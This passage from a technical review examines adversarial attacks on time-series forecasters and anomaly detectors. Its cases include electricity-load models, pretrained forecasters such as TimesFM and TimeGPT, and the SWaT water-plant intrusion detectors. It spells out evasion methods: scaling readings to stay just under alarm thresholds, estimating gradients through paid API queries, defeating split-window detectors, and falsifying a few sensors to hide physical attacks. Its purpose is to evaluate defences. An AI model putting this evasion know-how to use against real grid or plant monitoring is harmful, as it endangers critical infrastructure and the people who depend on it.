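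An operator would care more about how wrong the forecast can get before an alarm sounds. The error could reach 225 kilowatts, about 30% of the typical load, with the autoencoder, and 108 kilowatts with the forecast-error alarm. The autoencoder allowed twice the error despite giving roughly twenty times as many false alarms. However, 108 kilowatts is close to the 115 that the forecast-error alarm permits on any model, so it reflects the alarm's threshold more than the training.

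### Three other datasets

Anand and Pappas did attack unhardened models on three more series from the Monash archive: hourly traffic in San Francisco, the daily flow of the Saugeen River in cubic metres per second, and daily births in the United States. They used the autoencoder alarm, fine-tuned on about 1% of the data, and kept the attack size the same before and after hardening.

| Dataset | Clean error, before → after | Error under attack, before → after | Rise caused by the attack, before → after |
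|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
| River Flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| U.S. Births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

Error under attack fell on all three, by 5%, 16% and 3%. On River Flow, though, the increase in error caused by the attack nearly doubled. The hardened model did better under attack there only because its clean error had dropped by 31%, and some extra training on clean data might have achieved the same. An operator would still prefer the hardened model, because it was more accurate under attack than the original was on clean data.

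On the births data, the attack raised the error by only 0.3%, so training on the tampered windows affected the forecaster almost the same way as training on clean ones. Nearly all the improvement on this dataset is also in clean error.

Traffic is the only dataset where the attack did serious damage and adversarial training reduced it. Training cut the increase in error caused by the attack by 8% but raised the error on clean data by 6%, and the attack still made the trained model's error five times as large. Each result is based on 50 test windows and has no margin of error.

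### An attack from data alone

With a linear forecaster, the forecast from a tampered window is the clean forecast plus what the model would forecast from the tampering alone. An attacker who adds something that looks like ordinary load can therefore predict the effect without knowing the model's weights. The easiest thing to add is a scaled copy of the window itself, since adding 16% to every reading adds 16% to every forecast.

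*Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems* (Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows that for linear systems without noise, security methods that use only recorded data have the same fundamental limits as methods that use the system's equations, provided the data are informative enough.

Spacetime isn't fully linear, but its nonlinear parts are smooth, so Anand and Pappas assume that it behaves almost linearly for small changes. Their attacker scales the readings until the forecast error is just below the threshold δ. Write y for the true outcomes, ŷ for the forecast and β for how well the two line up, where 1 means exactly the same shape. The forecast error then has size δ − s, with s a small safety margin, when

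‖ŷ‖ = β‖y‖ ± √( (δ − s)² − (1 − β²)‖y‖² )

The attacker divides this by the forecaster's gain, the usual ratio of forecast size to input size, to find how large the tampered input should be. If the forecaster is accurate, the attacker can estimate the gain well from past data, and β is close to 1. The formula then reduces to ‖y‖ plus or minus the margin below the alarm. For a steady load of 740 kilowatts, the norm over 12 hours is about 2,563. Multiplying the readings by 1.156 raises the forecast to about 855 kilowatts and the error norm to just under 400.

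Besides past readings, the attacker needs the alarm threshold and an estimate of the size of the true outcome. For electricity load, yesterday's readings would often give a good enough estimate, but a river in flood would be harder to estimate.

Anand and Pappas ran this attack on unhardened models with the forecast-error alarm:

| Dataset | Clean error | PGD | Data-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
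| Traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.2607 |
| River Flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| U.S. Births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

The reported advantage over PGD with small steps is at least 33% more error. On the electricity data, the data-only attack did about as much damage as PGD with small to moderate steps.

An attacker without the model can do serious harm, more than doubling the error on births, but the results don't show that access to the model is of little use. A white-box attacker could scale the readings too, so the worst white-box error on births is at least 922.4. PGD reached only 379.5 because it barely left the starting point. If the alarm covers the whole 12-day error, the threshold on births allows an average error of up to about 1,300, and PGD used almost none of that room. Weak attacks like this can make a model look far safer than it is. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep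 State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained one handwritten-digit classifier that was 99.92% accurate under PGD and 0.26% accurate under a stronger set of attacks.

The River Flow row is unreliable. PGD appears to improve the forecast, which should not happen when an attack follows the model's own gradients. The threshold of 10 also allows an average error of only 2.9 over 12 days, well below the clean error, so the alarm must have been sounding on some windows that had not been attacked.

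Nobody ran the data-only attack on a hardened model, so we don't know whether the training helps against it. It may not, because a window with every reading 16% higher looks just like a busier week. Training a forecaster to ignore the increase would probably raise its error on clean data, as it did for Tang and colleagues.

### A second alarm

The attacks above depend on the attacker knowing which alarm the operator uses. In a follow-up, *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) gave the operator a second alarm that the attacker had not planned for. The first alarm used the plant's physical equations, and the attack moved the operator's estimate of the plant's condition as far as it could without triggering that alarm. The second compared the readings with forecasts from TimesFM, a pretrained Google model used without retraining. In simulations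 of a small power grid, the first alarm missed the attack and the second caught it in all ten trials.

They also tried an attacker who could query the second alarm and had to evade both alarms. On a simulated weight on a spring with one sensor, this cut the shift in the operator's estimate from 0.637 to 0.007. But the attacker's search ran for only 20 iterations, so a longer search might have found a much more damaging attack.

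### Longer windows and longer forecasts

Anand and Pappas also worked out how the worst error depends on the forecaster's design. They simplified Spacetime to one layer that takes in the window and one that produces the forecast, with nothing nonlinear in between. The forecast is then the window multiplied by a matrix H. If the attacker's changes have a size (norm) of 1, the worst error equals the largest singular value of H, which is the largest factor by which H can stretch an input.

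The entries of H contain repeated multiplications because a change to an old reading enters the state, and each later time step multiplies what remains of it. After 84 hours, a factor of 0.9 leaves almost nothing of the change, while a factor of 1.05 makes it about sixty times larger. The same happens during forecasting, where the model takes its own predictions as input, so an error in the first forecast hour carries over into later hours. With a factor above 1, the worst error can grow exponentially with the length of the window or of the forecast.

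To test this, they trained simple linear forecasters on a noisy sine wave. The error under attack rose steadily as they lengthened the window or the forecast. However, the experiments don't isolate the exponential effect. When they varied the window length, the factor in the layer that reads the window was between 0.87 and 0.93, so the effect of old changes should have faded. When they varied the forecast length, the feedback factor was almost exactly 1. Longer forecasts also have more hours of error to add up, so the total can rise even if no single hour gets worse. Their theory also links vulnerability to the size of the forecasting layer's state, but tripling it from 2 to 6 raised the error only from 4.04 to 4.11.

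Qi and colleagues derived a related result, that the minimum error caused by tampering grows with input length in state-space models with fixed weights. In their image classifiers, the state-space layers enlarged the difference between clean and tampered inputs even after adversarial training, while attention and ordinary linear layers reduced it.

Anand and Pappas recommend keeping these feedback factors below 1, but doing so can reduce accuracy. A forecaster has to keep a daily cycle at full height throughout its forecast, and a factor well below 1 would make the cycle fade. The models trained on the sine wave ended up with a factor near 1 because the wave stays the same height.

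## Pretrained forecasting models attacked through queries

The forecasters in the earlier sections belonged to people who had trained them and could retrain them. By contrast, Google trained TimesFM, which Anand and colleagues used as a second alarm, once on billions of readings from many fields. A user gives it recent values from a series that wasn't in its training data and gets a forecast without further training. Researchers call such models pretrained forecasters, or time-series foundation models.

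Some pretrained forecasting models use language models or their methods. Chronos sorts each reading into one of a fixed set of value ranges and predicts the next range much as a language model predicts the next word. LLMTime writes the readings out as digits and has an ordinary language model continue the text. Nixtla trained TimeGPT on time series from the start, not on text, and sells access to it.

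In the benchmark *TS-Fault* (2026), the pretrained forecaster TimesFM had the lowest mean absolute error of 21 models on clean data. The benchmark then introduced structural faults, some of which changed regular patterns in the data, such as the daily cycle or the way related series move together. On the faulty data, the three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the three highest errors. Their mean squared errors rose from 0.5–0.7 to 153–166. Nobody had optimized these faults to harm the forecasts, so pretrained models can fail badly even without an attacker.

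### One model for every customer

A TimeGPT customer sends readings to Nixtla's servers and receives a forecast. The customer can't harden the model without access to its weights. An attacker also lacks access to the weights but can query the model by subscribing. Ma, Sun and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 requests in late 2025 (*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, 2025).

An attacker has a stronger position against a shared pretrained model than "black-box" suggests. Against a forecaster that a utility trained itself, an outsider usually has to build a surrogate and hope that the attack transfers. If every customer gets the same pretrained model, the attacker can search for damaging changes on a private account and send the victim only the tampered readings, so the search would not appear in the victim's logs. TimesFM's weights are public, so anyone can compute gradients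 through it, and the attack will work unchanged if the operator runs the released version. In both cases, the attacker still needs a way to alter the victim's readings, for example through a smart meter or an outside data feed.

TimesFM is at least immune to attacks through related series because, like DeepAR, it forecasts each series from its own past.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradient can measure it by querying the model. The fragile linear forecaster from the worked example had weights (2, −1.5, 0.4) and a window of 10, 9 and 8. If the attacker raises the first reading to 10.1, the forecast is 9.9, and if they lower it to 9.9, the forecast is 9.5. Dividing the change in the forecast, 0.4, by the change in the reading, 0.2, gives the first weight, 2. Four more queries give the other two weights. With a nonlinear model, this method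 gives the slope only near the current window, so the attacker has to measure again after each step.

Estimating gradients with two queries per reading is expensive. Some of the windows that Ma's team sent to TimeGPT had 480 readings, so a single gradient would take 960 queries. A month's subscription would cover about ten gradients, but PGD can use hundreds for one window.

The attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the readings at once, each up or down at random. In the example, raising all three readings increases the forecast by 0.9 per unit of change, and raising the first and third while lowering the second increases it by 3.9. The attacker multiplies each pattern of ups and downs by the rise it caused and averages the results. These two patterns give (2.4, −1.5, 2.4), which already has the right signs, and the average over all possible patterns is exactly (2, −1.5, 0.4). Natural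 evolution strategies, a standard method of this kind, draws the changes from a normal distribution. The estimate is noisy on a long window, but an attack that uses only the gradient's signs can tolerate a good deal of noise.

Another method, SimBA, works by trial and error instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a direction, takes a small step along it, and keeps the step if the forecast gets worse. If not, it tries the opposite step. A direction can be a single reading or a pattern spread over many readings, such as a slow wave.

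An attacker who does not know the future values can use queries to push the forecast as far as possible from the model's clean forecast, or as close as possible to a false one.

### Language models and TimeGPT

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, used query attacks on pretrained forecasters. Their targets included TimeGPT, LLMTime (running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral), and TimeLLM, which adds small trained layers to a frozen language model so it can process readings. The attack did much more damage than random noise across these models. They name no hardened model among the targets.

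Ma and colleagues reran the attack on energy data with a perturbation scale of 0.2. These are the mean absolute errors, before and after:

| Data | TimeGPT | TimeLLM | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer oil temperature, China | 0.269 → 0.345 | 0.257 → 0.368 | 0.245 → 0.324 |
| Electricity use, northern Illinois | 0.282 → 0.448 | 0.480 → 0.555 | 0.257 → 0.425 |
| Electricity use, Romania | 0.154 → 0.423 | 0.403 → 0.534 | 0.208 → 0.397 |

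The increases range from 16% to 175%. The largest was for TimeGPT on the Romanian data, where it had been the most accurate of the three. None of these models had been adversarially trained.

They also attacked TimesFM with gradients on the Illinois data. FGSM raised the error to 0.534, BIM to 0.651 and PGD to 0.665, so the query attack added about 40% as much error as PGD. The gradient attacks pushed the forecast towards zero, which on standardised data is the average load. If they had fully succeeded, the forecast would have been flat at that average and explained none of the variation in load. The clean forecasts explained 77.4% of the variation and the forecasts under PGD explained 16.1%, so PGD came most of the way to its target. PGD's error is not the worst case, because a different target could have done more damage at the same budget.

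### Six pretrained models, with and without gradients

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six pretrained models on eight datasets. The figures here come from the first version of the study (May 2025), which tested the models as released, without hardening them. The input was a window of 128 readings. Depending on the test, the attacker could change between a quarter and all of the readings, and the limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1. The results are averages over these budgets. The table gives the increase in error divided by the clean error, so 1 means the error doubled.

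| Model | Electricity, PGD | Electricity, SimBA | Solar power, PGD | Solar power, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 | – | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.53 | – | 1.64 |

TimesFM stands out for the size of its errors under PGD. On the electricity data, its clean error was 27% of the load, so under attack its average forecast must have missed by more than seven times the load. A simple range check would reject such forecasts. Ma's PGD raised TimesFM's error only to 2.6 times its clean value, but Ma used a smaller budget, a target that limited the damage, and a larger version of TimesFM, which Zhang's team also found less fragile.

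Access to the weights matters much less to an attacker who wants a believable forecast. The team also tried to steer forecasts towards chosen curves. When the target was half the clean forecast, PGD closed about 70% of the gap between TimesFM's forecast and the target, and SimBA closed about 61%. Across the five targets that rescaled or tilted the whole forecast, SimBA achieved 72% to 87% of PGD's effect on TimesFM. PGD's large advantage in the table therefore comes mostly from forecasts that no operator would believe.

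TimeMoE shows the opposite pattern. SimBA did more damage to it than PGD on all eight datasets, although PGD has strictly more information. TimeMoE routes its input through a few of many sub-networks, and Zhang's team suggests that this routing disrupts the gradients, an effect known as gradient masking. An evaluation that used only PGD would have ranked TimeMoE among the safest models on the list, even though SimBA more than doubled its error on solar power.

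Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD scores because they sort their input values into ranges. A tiny change usually leaves a value in the same range and the forecast unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. SimBA takes steps large enough to move a value into the next range, and it raised the errors of both models.

A third attack, ZOO, which measures the slope one reading at a time, was the weakest, probably because it had too few queries. Its limit of 500 queries allowed 250 measurements, or about two per reading. With steps of 0.05, it could move each reading by only about 0.1 when the budget allowed 0.5.

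Two further findings match results from simpler models. Lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings made forecasts more accurate on clean data, but multiplied the error under PGD by more than seven when the attacker could change half the readings. Forecasts were also most sensitive to changes in the last readings before them, which helps an attacker who can tamper only briefly.

### Searching by frequency

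An attacker with few queries has to choose carefully which changes to try. Any window of readings is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a size (magnitude) and a position in time (phase). *TSFAdv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses how sensitive forecasters are to changes in these waves' magnitude and phase, then uses the results to guide natural evolution strategies towards the sensitive frequencies. If a forecast depends mainly on a dozen waves, searching over those takes far fewer queries than searching over several hundred separate readings.

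The attack ran on seven network designs with a limit of 200 queries. A TimeGPT subscription like the one Ma's team had would cover 50 such attacks a month. *TSFAdv* measured the damage in two ways. The median gain was 38.78% on dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two curves while allowing for small shifts in time, and 26.47% on a measure of how far the slopes of the forecast disagree. These are improvements in the attack, so they don't show how inaccurate the forecasts became. The study concludes that existing defences are ineffective against changes of this kind, but its summary doesn't name those defences, so it is unclear whether the models attacked included any hardened ones.

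Wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the window, were also the best directions for SimBA in Zhang's comparison of query attacks. They worked better than changes to single readings.

### The same tampering in every window

Su and colleagues object to attacks that give the same reading different false values in different windows, so their attack gives each reading a single false value.

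1. Compute the gradient for every window in the record.
2. For each reading, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
3. Move the reading one step in the direction of the sum, with momentum from earlier steps, and keep it within 10% of its true value.
4. Repeat ten times.

Su's team tested the attack on four recent forecasters of different designs, each trained on the dataset used in the test. None was pretrained or hardened. The windows and the forecasts were both 96 steps long. On electricity data, the attack raised the mean squared error by 25.7% on average, and by 55.6% for the one transformer. The best older attack raised it by 8.4% on average, and PGD by 5.4%. When the team computed the attack on one of the four models and used it on the others, the average rise was 8.0%, against 4.4% for the best older attack. On road traffic data, the average rise from transferring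 the attack this way was only 2.1%.

This comparison put the older attacks at a disadvantage. To make them consistent across windows, the team kept, for each reading, the change from one randomly chosen window. A gradient attack picks changes that work together within a window, but this selection mixes changes from many windows. The small increases for PGD therefore show that this crude repair works badly, and are weak evidence of how much damage the consistency constraint prevents.

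Su's attack also relies on future data, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to keep its false readings consistent. The sum in step 2 includes windows that begin at the altered reading and extend 95 steps beyond it, and the loss for those windows uses outcomes from another 96 steps. With hourly data, the false value for three o'clock today depends on readings and outcomes from almost eight days ahead. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, restrict the attacker to recent readings as they arrive, but give it full access to an unhardened CNN. They report errors up to 2.42 times the baseline while tampering with fewer than 10% of time steps. However, those errors cover only the attacked steps, and the attack strikes when the forecaster's prediction interval is unusually wide, so those steps were probably harder to forecast anyway.

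An attack through queries would have to use only past readings and give each one a single false value. It would also have to estimate gradients for many overlapping windows together, which would take many more queries than causing one bad forecast does.

### Fine-tuning on attacks

Adversarial training from scratch would take a great deal of computation for a model that has learned from billions of readings. Fine-tuning, which briefly continues the training of a finished model, takes much less. The December 2025 revision of Zhang's study reports that fine-tuning on adversarial examples made models substantially more robust with little computation, even when the fine-tuning data came from outside the domain of the test data. A company like Nixtla could therefore harden its model once for all customers without having their data. Few groups, if any, have published another test of adversarial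 training on pretrained forecasters.

The gains would be most convincing if they held against query attacks as well as PGD. Fine-tuning on PGD examples might only make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker, and TimeMoE, a pretrained forecaster, resists PGD but fails under SimBA. A fair test would also compare adversarial fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, not just with the released model, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes how a model reacts to small changes in its input. *SIFT* (2026), which proposes a better way to fine-tune pretrained forecasters, finds that they tend to overfit, so that slight changes to the input can cause disproportionately large changes in the output.

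*Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Achar, 2026), a master's project, edits the weights directly instead. The method finds the layer of TimesFM 2.5 that turns a tampered window into a bad forecast, then alters one weight matrix in that layer so that the tampered window produces the clean forecast. On four electricity series, this cut the mean squared error under PGD by factors of 96 to 860, and edits at the same layer also repaired forecasts under FGSM and BIM attacks. But the edit needs the clean forecast as its target, so the operator must already have found the attack and recovered the true readings. An attacker could also compute a new attack on the edited weights, as with stored examples.

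### Checking the readings before the forecast

Ma and colleagues decided against retraining mainly because customers can't retrain a model they reach only through a company's servers. They add that adversarial training is costly for large models, requires examples of attacks, and often makes forecasts worse on clean data. The first reason is decisive for customers but doesn't apply to the company that owns the model. The fine-tuning result weakens the objection about cost.

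The proposed alternative is a detector that runs before the forecast and needs only query access to the model. It relies on pretrained forecasters accepting windows of any length.

1. Split the window into its odd-numbered and even-numbered readings (or take every third or fourth reading).
2. Request a forecast from each part.
3. Measure how similar the forecasts are, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two curves have the same shape.
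4. Raise an alarm if the similarity falls below a threshold set on clean data.

In clean data, half the readings still show the daily pattern, so the forecasts agree. An attacker tunes the tampering to the whole window, and it affects each half differently. In the main tests on TimeGPT, TimeLLM and TimesFM, the detector missed 0% to 8.7% of query attacks and raised false alarms on 0% to 7.2% of clean windows. Against FGSM, BIM and PGD on TimesFM, it missed at most 1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.9% of clean windows, or about one a day when forecasting every hour. Each check also uses two to four extra queries.

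These attackers didn't try to fool the detector. The team also tested what it called an adaptive attack, which changed only 40% of the readings, and the detector still missed just 1% of attacks. But that attack also targeted only the forecast. A proper adaptive attack would push the forecasts from the whole window and from its parts in the same direction. Varying which parts to compare gives the defender little protection. Ma and colleagues count 63 ways of combining the six similarity scores from four parts, but an attack that keeps all six scores high passes every combination.

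An attacker could also evade the detector more simply by scaling every reading, because the Pearson correlation ignores the size and level of a curve. If the attacker raises every reading by 16%, as in the data-only attack on electricity load, the forecasts from all the parts should rise by about 16% and keep their shapes. The similarity score would hardly change, so the detector would probably miss the attack.

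### Repairing the readings

When a detector flags a window of readings as suspicious, the operator has no other recent data to forecast from. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore clean the flagged readings and forecast from the result. They too leave the forecaster unchanged, arguing that adversarial training can require a lot of compute for large models and can overfit to known attacks.

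The detector computes 100 features of the window and its forecast. For one of them, the forecaster predicts the later part of the window from the earlier part, so this check needs no future data. Six small networks each evaluate one group of features, and a seventh combines their outputs to accept or reject the window. If the window is rejected, the repair step finds a similar clean window from the same customer's past. It then uses wavelets to split the rejected window into slow and fast components and shrinks the small ones by an amount based on the clean window.

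The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 on three energy datasets under two attacks, including the query attack from Liu, Jiang and colleagues. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, within the 16 milliseconds that an industry standard allows for some control messages.

This detector, too, may miss unfamiliar attacks, because it learns by trial and error from windows labelled clean or adversarial. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their threshold on clean data alone.

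The repair reduced the squared difference between the tampered and true readings by up to 83%, so even at best about 41% of the tampering remains when measured by its size instead of its square. The type of tampering that remains matters more than the amount, because the forecast may be most sensitive to what the repair leaves in place. Shrinking small wavelet components works well on jagged noise that changes from one reading to the next, but a slow drift or a slightly taller daily peak looks like real demand and is likely to survive. An attacker who searches by frequency can choose to tamper only with slow waves like these.

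## Electricity demand: detectors that compare readings with a prediction

Ma's and Shi's detectors look for tampering to protect a forecast. Many other detectors use a forecast only to check readings. They predict the next reading and raise an alarm if the actual reading is far from the prediction. This fails when the attack also shifts the prediction. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri (2025) trained three predictors of household electricity use to resist such shifts, and one detector's average detection rate rose from 55% to 99%. But four-fifths of the surge sizes in the test were above 20 kilowatts, more than most houses can draw, and the trained detectors were never tested against a gradient attack.

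### How a prediction can follow an attack

Suppose a house normally draws 1 kilowatt, and an alarm sounds when a reading differs from the predicted value by more than 2 kilowatts. An attacker switches on devices that add 12 kilowatts for three hours. Consider two predictors. The follower puts 90% of its weight on the last reading and 10% on the usual 1 kilowatt. The steady predictor reverses these weights.

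| Minute | Reading | Follower's prediction | Gap | Steady prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First minute of the surge | 13 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| The other 179 minutes | 13 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| First minute afterwards | 1 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With the follower, the alarm sounds for one minute of the surge and again when consumption returns to normal. If the surge built up by half a kilowatt a minute, the follower's gap would never exceed 1.65 during the surge, and the operator would get no warning.

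The steady predictor catches the whole surge, but it also raises long false alarms. When the resident runs a 3-kilowatt oven for an hour, the predictor's gap is 2.7 and the alarm sounds the whole time. The follower sounds the alarm for only two minutes, one when the oven comes on and one when it goes off. The follower may also be more accurate on ordinary days, because consumption usually changes little from one minute to the next. For this reason, Madabhushi and Dewri warn in *Characterizing Prediction Model Responses to Attack Inputs* against choosing a detector's predictor by accuracy alone.

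Detectors that reconstruct their input have the same weakness. An autoencoder that has learned to copy any input gives both normal and abnormal windows a score near zero, so more training can make a detector worse. But with the probabilistic detector in *GT-PSSM* (2026), detection improved as the model fitted its training data better.

### Training on sudden surges

In the 2025 study, the attacker uses a botnet to switch on air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers in many homes at once. The attacker falsifies no readings, and the meters correctly record the extra demand. Madabhushi and Dewri estimate that 600,000 smart thermostats, each controlling two 1-kilowatt air conditioners, could shift 35 gigawatts, but those figures multiply to only 1.2 gigawatts. In their simulation of a small grid, brief surges of 30 megawatts left the frequency within its safe range, while a sustained surge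 caused a generator to fail.

Their detector runs in a single home and predicts each reading from the previous 60. They tried three predictors: a plain feed-forward network (MLP) with one hidden layer, an LSTM, and a CNN-LSTM, which passes the readings through convolutional layers before an LSTM. They trained the predictors on minute-by-minute readings from the household whose daily averages Krishan's team forecast. They tested them on a later year from the same house, a house in Mexico with readings every minute, and a Norwegian household with hourly readings.

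For the adversarial training, they altered 5% of the training windows with versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD. Each version changed only the last reading, by 4 to 13 kilowatts, and kept the true next value as the target. The network thus learns that a jump in the latest reading is of little use in predicting the next one.

They also reversed the sign in the attack formulas, so each step moves the reading in the direction that lowers the prediction error. This works with FGSM because a single step of several kilowatts usually goes far past the point of zero error. An iterative attack with small steps could settle near that point and produce an example with almost no error to learn from.

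The gradient methods appear only in the training. The tests used two other kinds of attack, neither of which depends on the model: constant surges of 1 to 100 kilowatts, and ramps that build up to the same sizes. The attacks covered between 5% and 100% of the minutes, chosen at random. Here are the averages for the first house:

| Predictor | Training | Surges detected | False alarms | Ramps detected | False alarms |
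|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | ordinary | 55.3% | 48.4% | 51.5% | 49.2% |
| | FGSM | 98.6% | 5.0% | 79.6% | 5.5% |
| | BIM | 98.5% | 5.1% | 79.6% | 5.5% |
| | PGD | 98.6% | 4.6% | 81.4% | 5.0% |
| LSTM | ordinary | 51.4% | 44.1% | 52.4% | 45.5% |
| | FGSM | 95.1% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| | BIM | 45.2% | 18.7% | 44.0% | 20.4% |
| | PGD | 55.7% | 38.7% | 52.4% | 33.0% |
| CNN-LSTM | ordinary | 96.4% | 5.9% | 79.8% | 7.9% |
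| | FGSM | 96.1% | 5.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% |
| | BIM | 96.2% | 5.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% |
| | PGD | 96.3% | 5.3% | 81.0% | 7.5% |

Before adversarial training, the MLP and the LSTM performed barely better than chance. Their predictions rose with the surges, reaching as high as 50 kilowatts for the MLP and about 14 for the LSTM. After training, both stayed under 5. The CNN-LSTM's predictions never went above about 8, and it had little to gain from the training, so an operator could get most of the benefit by choosing the CNN-LSTM instead.

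The exception is surges below 20 kilowatts that fill more than 70% of the minutes, which most resemble a sustained attack with real appliances. On these surges, the ordinary CNN-LSTM detected 61% of attacked minutes and the PGD-trained one detected 66%. FGSM training raised the MLP's detection rate from 28% to 89% and the LSTM's from 50% to 94%.

It isn't clear why BIM and PGD failed with the LSTM. The reversed sign may be the cause, although BIM worked as well as FGSM for the MLP. The training run may also have been unlucky. When Madabhushi and Dewri trained eleven LSTMs on three months of data each, BIM raised the average precision (the share of alarms that were right) from 0.59 to 0.75, almost as much as FGSM did. The MLP's precision there rose only from 0.48 to 0.60 with FGSM, so two in five of its alarms were still false.

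Training on random changes to the last reading worked about as well as adversarial training for the MLP. It helped the LSTM less than FGSM did and made the CNN-LSTM worse. Random noise was a poor substitute in Goodfellow's experiments because a gradient attack coordinates small changes across hundreds of inputs. Here only one reading changes, so the gradient only determines whether it goes up or down.

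### What the detection rates measure

The anomaly score in this study is the gap between the reading and the prediction, divided by the average of all earlier gaps. This makes large surges easy to detect with any predictor whose predictions don't rise with them. If half the minutes have a 50-kilowatt surge, the average gap is about 25 kilowatts and each attacked minute scores about 2. Even if nearly all the minutes have the surge, they score about 1, which is still above the threshold of 0.92 for the MLP and the CNN-LSTM. Normal minutes score close to zero because the surges raise the average.

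The false-alarm rates in the table therefore apply to a house under attack. Madabhushi and Dewri set that threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores on validation data, so in a house that is not under attack, about one minute in five would trigger an alarm, or about 288 alarms a day.

The score probably also explains why the detectors missed more ramps than constant surges. Early in a ramp, the gap is below the running average, however large the ramp later becomes. When attacks covered at most 30% of the minutes, most ramps lasted only a minute or two, and detection was almost the same for both types of attack. When attacks covered 80% to 100% of the minutes, detection was 18 to 33 percentage points lower for ramps in the four cases for which Madabhushi and Dewri give a breakdown. They attribute this to small steps that resemble normal fluctuations, which must also play a part when the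 ramp is small.

Results on the other two datasets were very similar. The FGSM-trained MLP detected 99.0% of surges in the Mexican house and 99.5% in the Norwegian one. Madabhushi and Dewri take this as a sign that the method generalises, but the networks had learned to predict the next minute and the Norwegian readings are an hour apart, so detection can't depend much on accurate prediction. It mostly reflects the size of the surges, and a fixed alarm at 20 kilowatts would have caught four-fifths of the surge sizes.

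The training's effect on accuracy on ordinary days is unknown, because the only published prediction errors are for attacked data. On that data, FGSM training reduced the MLP's root-mean-square error from 20.42 kilowatts to 0.91 and the LSTM's from 8.03 to 1.21, while the CNN-LSTM's was 0.33 with or without the training. These errors must be measured against what the house would have drawn without the surge, since predictions below 5 kilowatts would be far off the surges themselves. An error of 0.91 is still large for this house, whose consumption has a standard deviation of about 1 kilowatt, so a model that always predicted the average would do nearly as well. Madabhushi and Dewri also found that the trained models tend to underestimate consumption, which could cause false alarms when residents really do use more power.

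A simpler way to stop a predictor from following a surge is to keep flagged readings out of its input. In the worked example, the follower's first gap of 12 triggers an alarm. If the detector then stores its own prediction of 1 in place of the reading of 13, the next prediction is again 1 and the alarm continues. Anand and colleagues made this kind of substitution with forecasts from TimesFM, which improved the operator's estimate of the plant's condition over 20 simulated trials. Substitution wouldn't stop a ramp slow enough to avoid the first alarm, and after a lasting, legitimate change the alarm might never stop. Madabhushi and Dewri didn't compare their training with substitution.

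### False alarms on satellites and servers

Researchers have attacked undefended detectors of this type for years, with two different goals. Tariq and colleagues mostly caused false alarms. The detector for the Korean satellite predicts readings in ten subsystems, and PGD multiplied its prediction errors by 5 to 42. This pushed every score above the threshold, so the alarm no longer distinguished anomalies from normal readings. The same attack computed on a simpler surrogate multiplied the errors by 2 to 26. A third detector combines prediction with reconstruction, and its F1 on data from a Mars rover fell from 0.950 to 0.687 with the white-box attack and to 0.727 with the surrogate.

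These attackers could alter every sensor and only had to widen the gap between the readings and the prediction, which almost any disturbance the model doesn't expect will do. Someone who is damaging a plant has the harder task of narrowing that gap, and probably controls only some of the sensors.

### Hiding an attack with a few sensors

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, studied that attacker on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant where researchers had staged 36 physical attacks. An LSTM predicted each sensor's next reading, and an alarm sounded when the gaps between predicted and reported readings, added up over ten seconds, exceeded a threshold. The attacker knew the detector and how the plant would behave, but not the random sensor noise, and could replace the data that chosen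 sensors sent to the detector.

When the detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 of the 34 attacks (two pairs ran together, so each pair was counted as one attack). The attacker could hide 23 of those 24 by falsifying 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker hid 27 of them by falsifying 3.74 signals on average. Sensor noise exposed the rest. Hiding attacks by replaying recordings from normal days required falsifying about ten signals.

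Zizzo's team also tested the falsified readings on a second detector trained on the same data. Of the 23 successful attacks on the 12 sensors, 18 also worked on the second detector, but only 15 of the 27 on the full set did. Retraining a detector therefore gives some protection against an attacker who has an older copy, as it did for the forecasters hardened on stored examples.

A false reading changes the next prediction, but the detector also compares that reading with the previous prediction. In the experiments, a step that should have lowered the alarm score often raised it, and the attack became reliable only when the search adjusted the size of each step. Testing a defence using PGD with fixed steps might therefore make such a detector look more robust than it is, because the attack could fail.

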